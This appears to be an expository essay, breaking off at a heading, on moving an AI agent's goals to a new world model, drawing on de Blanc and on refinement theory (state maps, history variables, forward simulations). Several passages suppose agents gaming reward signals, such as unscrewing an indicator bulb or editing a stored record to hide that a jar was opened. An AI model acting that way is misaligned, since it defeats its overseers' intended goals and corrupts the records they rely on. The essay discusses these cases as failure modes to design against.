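# Moving an agent's goals to a new world model: when records of the past or predictions of the future are needed

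## Goals that are written in terms of a world model

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal made sense in its old model of the world but has no definite meaning in its new one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, used the phrase for artificial agents that upgrade or replace the model their programmers gave them. An "ontology" here is the set of things and conditions from which an agent builds its model.

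The usual remedy is translation, which means working out how the old model would have described the world that the new model describes, then applying the old goal to that description. This assumes that the new model's description of the present contains enough information to determine the old one. Sometimes it doesn't, and the missing information may lie in the past or even in the future. Computer scientists ran into the same problem decades ago while trying to prove programs correct. Refinement theory, the branch of computer science that relates detailed and abstract descriptions of one system, has exact results about when the problem arises.

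### States, traces and trajectories

A world model has a set of possible states of the world, actions the agent can take, observations it can receive, and transitions, which are rules for how one state leads to another. De Blanc uses a finite model. At each time step, the model takes in a symbol for the agent's action, moves to a state that depends on that action and the previous state, and outputs a symbol for what the agent perceives, which depends only on the new state. The agent never sees the state itself. Both the choice of the new state and the choice of the output symbol can be random.

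An agent can have such a model even if nobody wrote it down. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent reliably achieves multi-step goals, its behavior determines estimates of the transition probabilities, with bounded error.

For example, a drinks machine might have a column of cans hidden behind a metal front. After a customer puts in a coin, the tray holds either a can or the returned coin. The state is the model's complete description of the machine at one moment, including the number of cans in the column and whatever is in the tray. A trace is the record of what happened on the outside: coin, can, coin, can, coin, coin back. A trajectory is the full sequence of states behind that record. Here the column starts with two cans, drops to one and then to none, and stays empty after the last coin.

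Many trajectories can produce the same trace. A customer who has bought a single can cannot tell from that purchase whether the column started with two cans or twenty. *Forward and Backward Simulations* (Lynch and Vaandrager, 1995) makes the same distinction in different terms. It defines an "execution" as an alternating sequence of states and actions, and its trace as what remains after deleting the states and any internal actions.

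A utility function over states assigns a number to each state, with higher numbers for better states. Suppose the machine's operator wants it never to be empty, and sets U = 1 for every state with at least one can in the column and U = 0 for all others. This goal is about the column, which is hidden, and the tray provides only evidence about it.

A designer could avoid having to move goals between world models by writing them in terms of observations, because the possible sequences of observations stay the same when the agent changes its model. De Blanc notes that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, works this way, since it maximises the values that arrive in its reward channel. He finds this unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes that the builders wanted, and the agent may seek to manipulate the signal. For example, an agent rewarded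 for keeping the "sold out" light off could earn its reward by unscrewing the bulb.

### What happens when the states change

De Blanc's opening example is an agent that uses a classical physics model and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. A state in this model lists atoms with their positions and velocities. The goal is then a calculation that averages the kinetic energy (½mv²) of the atoms inside the region, converts the average into a temperature, and gives the state a high score if the result is near the target.

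Now the agent adopts quantum physics. In the usual formulation, a state is a wave function, which is used to calculate the probabilities of measurement results. The old calculation fails at its first step, because it picks atoms from a list of their positions and speeds, and the new state contains no such list. De Blanc notes that utility depends on temperature and temperature depends on the movement of atoms, but atoms are not clearly defined objects in the quantum picture, which may not refer to them.

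Quantum physics also has a concept of temperature, but it differs from the one in the utility function, and somebody has to decide that it is the right successor. The choice matters because, in quantum theory, the atoms of a solid have some kinetic energy even at absolute zero. Calculating the temperature from that energy by the classical method would therefore give a value above zero.

When an agent's goals refer to objects that are missing from its new world model, its behavior depends on how its designers built it. Wei Dai's essay *Ontological crisis in humans* describes a hypothetical robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model contains everyday objects such as coins, until a prankster replaces it with a model based on particle physics. The robot's utility function no longer receives the objects it was written for, so it throws an error and the robot crashes.

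An agent can fail in worse ways than crashing. *Ontology identification*, a long treatment of the same problem, considers an agent that maximises the amount of diamond, where diamond means carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. The agent can only consider hypotheses in which the universe is made of classical atoms, so it can't adopt a quantum model when it sees the results of quantum experiments. Its simplest remaining hypothesis is that an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what appears on the agent's webcam. It then tries to make diamond in the imagined universe outside that computer. Forbidding the change of model therefore doesn't protect the goal, because the utility function still returns values, but for a world that doesn't exist.

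### The standard repair

Call the model in which someone first wrote the goal the old model, and the one the agent now uses the new model. The standard repair leaves the old utility function U alone and changes what goes into it. Find a function f that takes each new state s to the old state it corresponds to, and score the new state by

$$U(f(s)).$$

The function f is a state map, and the resulting utility function on new states is the transferred goal. De Blanc writes this as U ∘ φ, where φ can return a probability distribution over old states instead of a single state, and gives an algorithm for finding φ. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay describes the construction as two processes run in sequence. The first produces a map of the world and the second produces a value judgement from that map, so together they give a value judgement about the world.

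For the drinks machine, transferring the goal can be trivially easy. The operator opens the front and finds two columns of cans, the left one emptying before the right. A state in the new model consists of the number of cans in each column, l and r, and the contents of the tray. The state map adds the two numbers, f(l, r) = l + r, so the transferred goal is satisfied whenever l + r is at least 1.

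But f takes only the present new state as input. Suppose instead that the old model counted the cans sold since Monday, and the goal was to sell fifty a week. The new model tracks only the cans that are left, and the operator refills the machine at irregular times, so the week's sales can't be calculated from the present contents. Or suppose that in the old model the flavour of the next can is fixed when the machine is loaded, while in the new model a wheel inside the machine selects the flavour at the moment of sale. In this case, the next flavour is missing from the present new state because it has not yet been determined in the new model.

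The present state in the new model may not contain enough information to determine the state in the old one. In some such cases, no map from new states to old ones exists until someone adds a component to the new state. This component is either a record of something past, which computer scientists call a history variable, or a prediction of something future, which they call a prophecy variable.

Two world models can assign the same probabilities to everything that could be observed and still leave open how to translate one model's hidden variables into the other's. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents who agree on these probabilities but explain the observations with different hidden variables. They give further conditions under which one agent can guarantee that its hidden variables are a function of the other's.

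### Refinement, and why programmers cared about it

To make the question precise, we need to define how the two models relate. Computer scientists say that the new model refines the old one if every trace the new model allows is also a trace the old model allows. The two-column drinks machine refines the one-column machine, because the one-column machine can produce every sequence of coins and cans that the two-column machine can. The new model may allow less than the old one. If it adds that the machine holds at most twenty cans and cannot be refilled, it rules out a run of twenty-one cans, and refinement still holds. If it adds that cans sometimes jam, so that a customer can lose a coin and get nothing, refinement fails, because the old model had no such trace.

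Two conventions make the comparison fair. The first is that the definition of refinement ignores stuttering steps, which are steps that change nothing the coarser model records. *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) uses the example of a clock that displays only the hour. A clock that also displays minutes goes through 59 steps between one change of hour and the next, and the hour-only description records none of them. Without this convention, a more detailed model would fail to refine a coarser one merely because it has more steps.

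The other convention is a shared vocabulary for what counts as observable. In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Abadi and Lamport (1988) imagine two descriptions of a register (a small storage cell in a processor), one giving its starting value as a negative integer and the other as a string of bits. To tell whether the descriptions agree, one must first decide how to read the bits as an integer. De Blanc similarly assumes that the sets of possible actions and sensor readings belong to the agent's body and that both models use them unchanged.

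Abadi and Lamport wanted to prove that a detailed program correctly implements an abstract specification. For example, the specification might describe a queue, where elements leave in the order they arrived. The natural specification mentions the sequence of elements now waiting, although a user sees only what goes in and out. The program might keep the elements in an array. On Abadi and Lamport's definition, the program implements the specification if the specification allows every externally visible behaviour that the program allows, which is trace inclusion again.

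To prove this, one shows that every run of the program has a matching sequence of queue contents that the specification permits. In general, the contents that match at one moment could depend on the whole run, including later parts, which can make the proof quite difficult. The proof is much easier if the matching contents depend only on the program's state at that moment, because a single function then gives the match and the prover can check single steps instead of entire runs. Abadi and Lamport call such a function a refinement mapping, which is another name for a state map. Lamport and Merz trace the idea to the "abstraction function" that Tony Hoare introduced for programs that only turn an input into an output.

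Engineers use these methods on large systems. *TLA-Prover* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services has used TLA+, a language for writing such specifications, since 2011 on services including S3 and DynamoDB, and that Microsoft has used it on its Cosmos DB database. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on specifications of real systems, includes refinement among the kinds of property that AI agents have to prove or disprove.

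This closely matches the problem with goals. The program corresponds to the new model, the specification to the old model, and the queue contents to the old state that someone wants to read off the array. Abadi and Lamport prove nothing about utilities, though, so applying their results to goals is an inference. The closest work on agents is in planning. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) describes a framework with an abstract and a detailed theory of what an agent can do, and a mapping that ties each abstract action to a detailed program and each abstract fact to a condition in the detailed theory. In this framework, *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) shows that if an abstract plan is sure to bring about a condition, then some detailed version of the plan is sure to bring about the translated condition. This carries a goal from one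 model to another, but it requires a mapping that fits both theories, and for an agent in an ontological crisis, it is uncertain whether such a mapping exists.

A programmer cares about the visible behaviour and uses the sequence of waiting elements only to describe it. An agent with a utility function over states may care only about the hidden part. The operator of the drinks machine, for example, wants cans in the column rather than a proof that coins and cans alternate properly.

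We first assume refinement, which means that the old model allows every trace the new one allows. Later we consider what happens to a goal when the new model allows traces that the old one ruled out. The assumption is restrictive, because agents often change models when the old one made false predictions. This happened in the move from classical to quantum physics. Classical physics implies that a hot body should radiate without limit at short wavelengths, and no real body does. De Blanc's temperature example therefore breaks the assumption. Refinement also concerns only which traces are possible, not how probable they are. We still start with it because it rules out false predictions as a cause of failure. If a state map can fail to exist even under refinement, the cause must lie in what each model determines at each moment.

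## Reading the old state off the new state

Finding a state map is easy when someone can open the drinks machine and look at the columns. An agent with only its two models has to work out the map from their structure, and de Blanc gives a procedure for this.

### Fitting a map to two models

His models are finite, so a few matrices describe them completely. If a model has n states, each action x has an n × n transition matrix, Tˣ. Each column gives the probabilities of the possible next states from one present state. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

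The map φ is also a matrix. Each new state has a column that gives the probabilities of the old states that might correspond to it. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on their states' labels. If the models are identical apart from the labels, φ should pair up the matching states, and if they are nearly identical, it should nearly do so. He expects the two models to be similar because both describe the same reality.

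States can be paired in both directions, so he fits a second map, from old states to new ones, at the same time. He writes it as φ⁻¹, but it may not be a true inverse, so ψ is a less misleading name. Together, the maps should let either model stand in for the other. For example, to predict what action x does in a new state, the agent could translate the state into the old model with φ, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back with ψ. The result should be close to what the new transition matrix gives directly. The same should hold when the new model stands in for the old one, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

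To measure closeness, de Blanc uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a distribution q approximates a true distribution p:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The divergence is zero when q equals p, and infinite when q gives no probability to something that p allows. If p makes a single outcome certain, the formula reduces to ln(1/q), where q is now the probability that the approximation gives to that outcome. For two matrices, he adds up the divergences of their columns. He treats the models' own matrices as the truth and the translated ones as approximations, and looks for the φ and ψ that minimise

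$$\sum_x D(T^x_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\psi T^x_{\text{old}}\varphi)+D(A_{\text{new}}\,\|\,A_{\text{old}}\varphi)+\sum_x D(T^x_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\varphi T^x_{\text{new}}\psi)+D(A_{\text{old}}\,\|\,A_{\text{new}}\psi).$$

(The formula that de Blanc printed has an extra factor in both of the terms for sensor readings, which makes the sizes of the matrices disagree. The version above follows his description in words.)

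### A corridor with one cell too many

De Blanc tried this on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end. It sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns the corridor has five cells.

He used a hill-climbing program, which makes small changes to the maps and keeps those that reduce the sum. Starting from random values, it found several local optima. The best of ten runs paired the left ends with each other, the right ends with each other, the second new cell with the second old cell, and the fourth new cell with the third old cell. The middle cell of the new corridor has no counterpart, and the map gave it a probability of 0.503 of being the second old cell and 0.496 of being the third.

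The transferred goal then gives a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 to every other cell, which is what most people would expect. (De Blanc allows that, with some stretching, the agent might instead stop one cell short of the end, because the corridor is longer than it thought.)

This goal is an easy test, though, because it concerns a cell that the agent can recognise by sight. The map does much worse in the middle of the corridor. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original state. This is roughly true of the old cells, each of which comes back to itself with a probability of at least 0.85. But in his figures, a round trip from the middle new cell returns there with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to end in the cell to its left (0.360) or right (0.355).

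Predictions also become less accurate. An agent that steps right from the middle cell is certain to arrive in the fourth. Multiplying out de Blanc's matrices shows that going through the old model gives the fourth cell a probability of only about 0.36 and the right end almost 0.5. This one column adds ln(1/0.36), or about 1.02, to the sum the program was minimising.

The middle cell also shows what φ misses by taking only the present new state as input. Suppose the agent starts at the left end and takes two steps right to the middle cell. In the old model, the same steps lead to the third cell. If it starts at the right end and takes two steps left, it reaches the same middle cell, but in the old model it would be in the second cell. The route could be used to choose between the two old cells, but φ doesn't receive it, so φ gives the same even split in both cases.

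### The staircase objection

Colthurst (2013) raised two objections to this method. The smaller one is that the agent shouldn't have to construct φ at all, because evidence that changes its model will usually suggest a translation as well. Special relativity, for example, limited relative velocities but also provided a rule for combining them. This seems right for theories that physicists write with the old theory in mind, but it is less convincing for a model that an agent has learned from data, whose states may come with no explanation of what they stand for.

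The larger objection applies even if φ is correct. For example, an agent might live on a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and value each position at its number. It then discovers that the line has a hundred positions, 0 to 99. The obvious map divides the new position by ten and rounds down. Under the transferred goal, every position from 10 to 19 is worth 1 and position 20 is worth 2, so an agent at 11 would gain nothing by walking to 19. Colthurst thinks the agent really wants utility to rise with every step, so that position x is worth x/10.

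To get one, Colthurst suggests starting with a prior over utility functions that favours smooth, symmetric and simple ones. The agent would then pick the function with the highest prior among those whose average over each group of ten new positions equals the old utility. (The ramp x/10 misses this requirement by a constant 0.45, which doesn't affect the agent's choices.) He calls the source of the prior "meta-preferences", and admits that naming them doesn't explain how to construct them.

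A commenter replied that de Blanc's φ is stochastic. The transferred utility is therefore an average over old states and can change smoothly as the probabilities change. In the corridor, if the agent valued each old cell by its number, from 1 to 4, the five new cells would be worth 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4, with no flat stretch. But nothing in the sum that de Blanc minimises favours smoothness, so the method may not produce a ramp in other cases.

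The reply also doesn't help with maps that give a single definite old state for each new one, which are the maps refinement theory studies. The staircase remains with these maps. I think whether this is a fault depends on the goal.

 For an agent that wants to be inside a particular room, a utility that jumps at the doorway is exactly right.

### What an exact map has to satisfy

The hill-climbing program returns its best φ even when the two models match badly, so a result doesn't prove that a faithful translation exists. Abadi and Lamport give conditions that a map either meets or fails. Their models have a set of states, a set F of initial states, a set N of allowed steps (each a pair of states), and a supplementary condition L on whole runs. Each state s has a visible part, Π(s), and a hidden part. Inputs belong to the visible part. Their example is a record of which keys on a keyboard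 are down, and the state could include an agent's latest action in the same way.

A function f from new states to old states is a state map if it meets four conditions:

- **R1:** Π(f(s)) = Π(s) for every new state s. The old state looks the same from outside as the new one.
- **R2:** f(F_new) ⊆ F_old. Initial states go to initial states.
- **R3:** If (s, t) ∈ N_new, then (f(s), f(t)) ∈ N_old or f(s) = f(t). Each new step matches either an allowed old step or a stuttering step.
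- **R4:** f(P_new) ⊆ L_old, where P_new is the set of runs that the new model allows. Translating such a run state by state gives a run that meets the old model's supplementary condition.

The first three concern single states and single steps, but R4 concerns complete runs, because L usually contains requirements that something eventually happen.

The map for the two-column drinks machine, f(l, r) = l + r, is a simple example. It doesn't change the contents of the tray, so R1 holds. R2 holds if the old model allows any number of cans at the start. A sale removes one can from one column and so lowers the sum by one, as R3 requires. If a spring moved a can from the right column to the left between sales, the sum would stay the same and the step would count as stuttering. R4 would matter if the old model included the condition that the operator always refills an empty machine eventually. The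 new model would then have to guarantee this too.

Colthurst's rounding map can also pass if the agent's sensors show only the old position and the extra small steps don't count as visible. His objection is therefore that even an accurate translation may not be enough to give the agent the right goal.

Manolios's *A Compositional Theory of Refinement for Branching Time* shows why a map needs restrictions like R1. One system counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, while another lists the prime numbers in order. Using a map that sends each number i to the i-th prime, one could "prove" that counting is a way of listing primes. If an agent's goal were for the number to be prime, the goal transferred through this map would be satisfied at every step. R1 excludes the map if the number is visible, but it doesn't restrict the hidden part of the state, and the goal may depend only on that part.

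### When a map is sure to exist

Abadi and Lamport prove that if a function meets the four conditions, the new model refines the old one. The converse matters more for moving goals, but it doesn't always hold, since the new model can refine the old one without there being a state map. Lynch and Vaandrager prove that refinement does guarantee a state map if two further conditions hold.

The first condition is that exactly one run leads to each state of the new model. Lynch and Vaandrager call such a model a forest, because its runs branch out from the initial states and the branches never rejoin. Each state then determines everything that happened before it. This condition is demanding, since a forest can never return to an earlier state. The corridor does not meet it, because a step right followed by a step left takes the agent back to where it was.

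The second condition is that the old model is deterministic, meaning that it has one initial state and the trace so far determines its present state. This is weaker than determinism in the everyday sense. A model of a visible coin toss can be deterministic in this way even if nothing determines the result in advance, because the trace includes the result once the coin lands.

The proof constructs the map directly. Take any new state s. Only one run leads to s, so s determines a trace. By refinement, the old model allows this trace too, and because the old model is deterministic, only one old state can come at the end of it. That old state is f(s). If past(s) is the trace leading to a new state and after(β) is the old state that follows a trace β, then

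$$f(s)=\text{after}(\text{past}(s)).$$

This function also respects transitions. Suppose an event a takes the new model from s to t. The trace leading to t is then the trace leading to s with a added at the end. The old model is in f(s) after the shorter trace and f(t) after the longer one, so a can take it from f(s) to f(t).

In this construction, the present state serves only as a way of looking up the past. The old state really comes from the trace.

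The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Every model refines itself, and the function that sends each state to itself is a state map even if the model is neither a forest nor deterministic. The drinks machine also fails both conditions. The new model isn't a forest, because many runs can lead to the same state. Two cans on the left and three on the right, for example, might remain after one sale or after five. The old model isn't deterministic, because the number of cans in the column can't be determined from the trace. Adding the two columns still works, because the states of both models represent the same quantity.

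When there is no map from the new state to the old state, the new state may have lost something about the past that the old state contains. This can happen if several runs lead to the same new state. Or, if the old model isn't deterministic, its state may contain something that no visible event has revealed yet.

The answer also depends on the definition of refinement. Manolios compares systems by the tree of possible futures from each state, and proves that under this definition a map always exists, without history or prophecy variables. This is less surprising given that his definition already requires each new state to have an old partner that can match, step after step, whatever the new system does next. Two models can have the same traces and still fail this requirement.

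### Is a complete physical state enough?

A good enough new model might make these problems disappear. If the new state is a complete physical description of the world, it seems that it must contain whatever was true in the old state.

There is a good argument that the new state can supply information about the past. Suppose the new model is reversible, meaning that each state has exactly one possible predecessor, as in Newtonian mechanics for a closed system of particles. The present state then determines every earlier state. If the state also includes a clock that shows how long ago the run began, exactly one run leads to each state, so the new model is a forest. If the new model also refines a deterministic old model, the theorem of Lynch and Vaandrager guarantees a state map, and the agent needs no separate record of the past.

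However, in most models that an agent could actually use, the new state doesn't determine the old one. In de Blanc's corridor, a step left from the first cell and a step left from the second both end in the first cell, so the present cell doesn't show which came before. The physical world may still contain a record of the previous cell, perhaps as footprints on the floor, but the model leaves footprints out. Models that group many physical states together often omit the details needed to recover the past.

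Actions make this harder because de Blanc's models treat them as inputs from outside the state. If the corridor were a ring, it would have no ends, and each action would be reversible. Anyone who knew that the agent had just stepped left could work out where it was before. But the current cell alone wouldn't show whether the last step was left or right. The argument would work only if the state included the agent's memory or some other record of its actions.

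Information about the future raises a different problem. Suppose the wheel that selects the flavour in the drinks machine turns constantly and stops when a coin goes in. Even a complete description of the machine doesn't determine the next flavour, because it depends on when the customer pays. Adding the customer to the state may help if the agent is someone else, but if the agent is the customer, the flavour depends on a choice it hasn't made yet. Even if a complete deterministic physics would fix this choice, the agent has to compare what would happen if it paid at different times, so the model it uses to decide has to leave its actions open.

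### The corridor doesn't satisfy refinement

The theorem about state maps assumes refinement, which de Blanc's example doesn't satisfy. If the agent starts at the left end and takes three steps right, it must see the right end in the four-cell corridor. In the five-cell corridor, it is in the fourth cell and sees neither end. The new model therefore allows a trace that the old one rules out. Lynch and Vaandrager prove that a state map can exist only if the old model allows every trace of the new one, so no exact map from the five cells to the four is possible. This means that no choice of φ and ψ could bring the sum down to zero, and that the hill-climbing program did not cause the even split in the middle cell.

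This depends on counting every move as a visible event. De Blanc's models do so because they take one action and give one sensor reading at each time step. He leaves models with time steps of different sizes for others to work out. Suppose instead that only changes in the sensor reading are visible. A walk from one end to the other then gives "left end, neither, right end" in both corridors, and an exact map becomes possible. One map sends the five new cells to old cells 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, and treats a move between the second and third new cells as stuttering. Another sends them to 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4. The two maps fit equally well but disagree about the middle new cell.

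An agent that counts its steps can't use this solution. Taking three steps without reaching the end is also the most obvious way to discover the fifth cell. More generally, no exact state map exists when an observation strictly contradicts the old model, because the new model has to allow what the agent saw and the old model rules it out. Refinement can still hold if the evidence only made the old model improbable, or if the agent changed models for another reason, such as wanting a simpler one.

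## When the new state has forgotten something: records of the past

Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a jar clean. In its old model, the jar is clean until someone first takes off the lid, and tainted from then on. The agent then adopts a new model that describes the jar by the temperature and the position of the lid. The new model better predicts how the contents change, but it does not track whether anyone has opened the jar before. In both models, the agent sees only the lid coming off and going back on.

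The new model refines the old one, because the old model also allows the lid to come off and go back on any number of times. But no state map exists. An unopened jar at 5 degrees starts in the state "lid on, 5 degrees". A state map must send initial states to initial states, so it must send this one to "clean". If someone takes the lid off and puts it back, the jar returns to the same state in the new model. No step in the old model makes a tainted jar clean, so the map must also send that state to "tainted". A function can't return both, so the transferred goal is undefined for a closed jar.

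One extra bit, called a history variable, solves the problem. This bit, h, starts at 0 and changes permanently to 1 when the jar is first opened. The map now sends a jar with h = 0 to "clean" and a jar with h = 1 to "tainted", and the agent achieves its goal as long as h remains 0.

### A clock and an average

Abadi and Lamport give the example of a clock that may have to display any number of the last binary digits of its tick count, so its state contains the complete count. A simpler clock stores and displays only the last digit. Its display alternates between 0 and 1, which the first clock's description allows. But the display is 0 after any even number of ticks, so no function can recover the count from it.

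Lamport and Merz describe a program that takes in whole numbers one at a time and outputs the average so far. One version stores the list of inputs, and another stores only their sum and how many there were. The two versions have the same traces, so each refines the other. The sum and count can be calculated from the list, but not the reverse. An agent can therefore transfer a goal written in terms of the sum and count to the version that stores the list. But it can't transfer the goal that nobody ever enters a negative number from the list to the sum and count, because the inputs 3 and −2 leave the second version in the same state as the inputs 0 and 1. Lamport and Merz recover the list by adding a variable to the second version that starts as an empty list and has each new input appended to it.

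A model can leave out a fact about the past that is useless for prediction even though the goal depends on it. Many people care whether a painting is the original, even if a copy would look the same and age in the same way. So it doesn't seem right as a general rule to say that a goal was badly written, or that the agent has no reason to care about past openings, because they make no difference to anything the new model predicts. Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, consider a similar complaint about specifications, that an abstract description shouldn't keep information about the past that the program can do without. They answer that this information sometimes makes the description simpler.

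### Adding a record without changing the predictions

An agent that adds a record to its new model presumably wants to keep the model's predictions. Abadi and Lamport give five conditions that guarantee this. Here s and t are states of the new model, and h and k are values of the record:

- **H1:** Every state of the extended model is a pair (s, h).
- **H2:** Removing the records from the extended model's initial states gives exactly the initial states of the new model.
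- **H3:** If the extended model can step from (s, h) to (t, k), then the new model can step from s to t, or s = t.
- **H4:** If the new model can step from s to t, then from any extended state (s, h) there is a step to (t, k) for some k.
- **H5:** A run of the extended model meets the supplementary condition exactly when the same run without the records does.

The proof that the traces stay the same has two halves. If we delete the records from any run of the extended model, H2, H3 and H5 imply that the result is a run the new model allows, so the extension adds no traces. Conversely, for any run of the new model, H2 provides a record for the first state, and H4 provides a suitable record after each step. H5 ensures that the resulting run meets the supplementary condition, so the extension removes no traces.

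H4 means that the record must never prevent anything from happening. If the lid jammed whenever h was 1, the extended model would rule out a second opening, and h would be part of the mechanism instead of a record.

In practice, nobody has to check these conditions one by one, because Lamport and Merz give a recipe that always meets them. The recipe is to choose a starting value for h and a rule that calculates its next value from its present value and the states before and after the step. For the jar, the rule sets h to 1 if the lid comes off and otherwise leaves it unchanged. *Revisiting Auxiliary Variables* (Merz and Lamport, 2017) uses the rule "add 1 at every step" to make a step counter, which would also supply the missing count for the one-digit clock.

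Lamport and Merz point out that when a proof uses a history variable, the actual hardware or software doesn't have to contain it. But an agent that chooses actions by a transferred goal needs the value of h, so it has to store the record or be able to work out the value.

### Keeping the old model running

It was easy to see what record the jar needed. For models in general, Lynch and Vaandrager use a forward simulation. Whereas a state map gives each new state a single old state, a forward simulation may give it several, which we can call its partners. It must meet two conditions:

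- Every initial new state has a partner that is an initial old state.
- Suppose u is a partner of s, and an event takes the new model from s to t. Then the old model can go from u to some partner of t with the same visible event. (If the event is invisible, the old model may stay where it is.)

The jar has a forward simulation even though it has no state map. A closed jar has two partners, "clean" and "tainted", and an open jar has only "tainted". Taking off the lid leads to "tainted" from either partner, and putting it back leaves "tainted" unchanged.

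Lynch and Vaandrager prove that a forward simulation exists exactly when we can add a history variable to the new model and then find a state map from the extended model to the old one. To turn a forward simulation into a history variable, they form pairs (s, u) of a new state and one of its partners, and update both states together. The record is the old state u, which the state map returns. If we ignore temperature, the jar has three such pairs (closed and clean, closed and tainted, and open and tainted), and the record is again one bit.

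They also prove that a forward simulation always exists if the new model refines the old one and the old one is deterministic. Unlike their theorem about state maps, this doesn't require the new model to be a forest, so several traces may lead to the same new state. If past(s) now stands for the set of all these traces, the partners of s are

$$f[s]=\{\text{after}(\beta) : \beta\in\text{past}(s)\}.$$

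The proof is the earlier one for state maps, applied to every trace in past(s) instead of a single one.

The agent keeps running its old model on the observed trace, and it updates both the old and new models whenever it acts or observes something. It uses the new model to make predictions and the old model to find the state that its utility function scores. It never has to work out how the two sets of states correspond, so it doesn't need anything like de Blanc's hill-climbing search.

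The same arrangement should work for planning, though this is an inference, since Lynch and Vaandrager wrote about proofs and not an agent's choices. The agent can use the new model to work out what it might observe if it followed a plan, then feed each possible sequence of actions and observations into a copy of the old model. Refinement guarantees that the old model can follow all of them. Any plan that involves taking the lid off the jar will end in "tainted", so the agent can reject it in advance. However, the agent has to keep running a model it has replaced, which may take a lot of computation if the old model was large.

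### Old models that leave choices open

The theorem assumes that the trace determines the old state, but an agent can sometimes keep an old model running even when the trace doesn't. *History-Determinism vs Fair Simulation* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) studies automata (abstract machines with states and transitions) that may allow more than one next state. Such an automaton is history-deterministic if some rule can make each choice from the events so far without any choice later proving wrong.

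They describe the matching of two automata as a game between two players, Adam and Eve. In our terms, Adam moves the new model one step at a time, and Eve answers each move with a matching step of the old model. Eve wins if she can keep up forever. If the old model is history-deterministic, she can keep up with every new model that refines it. For transition systems in general, the converse also holds, so if Eve can keep up with every such new model, the old model must be history-deterministic. For one standard class of automata, a computer can find the winner of the game in polynomial time, while checking refinement is PSPACE-hard, so it's unlikely that any method can check refinement quickly in all cases.

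But a state that lets Eve keep up may still be the wrong state for the goal. Suppose closing the jar in the old model leaves the lid either tight or loose, but nobody can see which. A tight lid comes off only with a twist, while a loose lid comes off with a twist or a pull. If the new model allows both a twist and a pull, Eve can win by always choosing "loose", because a loose lid is compatible with whatever happens next. An agent whose goal is to keep the lid tight would then give every closed jar a utility of 0, even if each lid later came off with a twist and so could have been tight. This problem doesn't arise with a deterministic old model, because only one old state fits the trace.

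### How much to store

The largest possible record is the entire past. Lynch and Vaandrager define the unfolding of a model, in which each state is a run of the original model from its start up to some moment. The unfolding has the same traces as the original, and it is always a forest because each state contains the only run that leads to it. An agent can therefore make any model meet the forest condition by remembering everything, but the record then grows with every step.

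Running the old model takes less memory, since the agent stores only the current old state, not how it got there. If the old model is finite, as de Blanc's are, this record has a fixed maximum size, such as ten bits for a model with a thousand states. A similar result holds for old models that leave choices open. Parity automata are finite automata that accept or reject endless sequences of events, and *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) states that whichever player can win Adam and Eve's game on them can do so with finite memory. If both models are parity automata and the old one can keep up, a bounded record is enough.

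The goal may need even less. The agent only has to know the utility of the old state, so it can treat two pasts as the same if they lead to the same new state and no later events could make their utilities differ. For the goal that nobody enters a negative number, one bit can replace the whole list of inputs. Or suppose the agent with the one-digit clock wants at least 1,000 ticks to have passed. It can count every second tick, when the display returns to 0, and stop counting at 500. This takes nine bits, even though the old state contained a number with no upper limit. (Reward machines, which attach a small record of this type to a reward function, come up below with goals about trajectories.)

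Other goals need a record that grows without limit. In a toy example from *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, a server tells the user whether each new number is the largest so far, the smallest, both or neither. One version stores the set of all inputs, and the other stores only the smallest and the largest. Suppose the goal is for the inputs to include every whole number between the smallest and the largest. If the inputs range from 0 to n, the agent needs one bit for each of the n − 1 numbers in between, because any of them may still be missing and the user may enter them in any order. Since n has no upper limit, an agent with a fixed amount of memory can't transfer this goal exactly.

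### When nobody kept the record

An agent that is still running its old model when it changes to a new one loses nothing, because it can copy the old model's current state and continue from there. Problems arise if it deletes the old model and its state and then tries to transfer the goal a week later, or if it first finds the jar after other people have handled it.

De Blanc suggests that an agent's designers could translate its utility function into all of its candidate models before turning it on. This would be a good time to add records, because the agent wouldn't have missed any events yet. But his map takes only a state as input, so his procedure wouldn't add any records.

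Without a record, the agent can only narrow the old state down to those that fit the present new state. Sometimes this is enough. An open jar is tainted whatever happened before, and if the sum of the inputs is negative, someone must have entered a negative number. But a closed jar could be either clean or tainted. The agent could look for evidence such as a broken seal, if its new model includes seals, or assign probabilities to the possible pasts. Opening the jar would also remove the uncertainty, but it would make certain that the jar was tainted and so defeat the agent's goal.

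The formal conditions don't rule out a record that starts too late. Suppose someone opened and closed the jar on Monday, and the agent starts its bit at h = 0 on Tuesday. All the conditions for a history variable and a state map hold, because they treat Tuesday as the beginning of the run. The agent then protects a jar that is already tainted. Starting the bit at 1 would be correct, but the map would then send an initial state to "tainted", which isn't an initial state of the old model. Allowing the correct value would require adding "closed and tainted" to the old model's initial states. The old model would then no longer be deterministic, because the trace since Tuesday wouldn't show whether the jar had been clean at the start.

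A record can also become wrong later. In the formal model, only the update rule changes h, but a real agent might be able to edit its own memory. If the agent scores plans by what the bit will contain, it could open the jar and set the bit back to 0. This is a version of de Blanc's worry about agents that manipulate their reward signals. The agent avoids this problem if it scores plans by whether anyone will have opened the jar, and treats the stored bit only as evidence of that.

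### Two routes to the middle of the corridor

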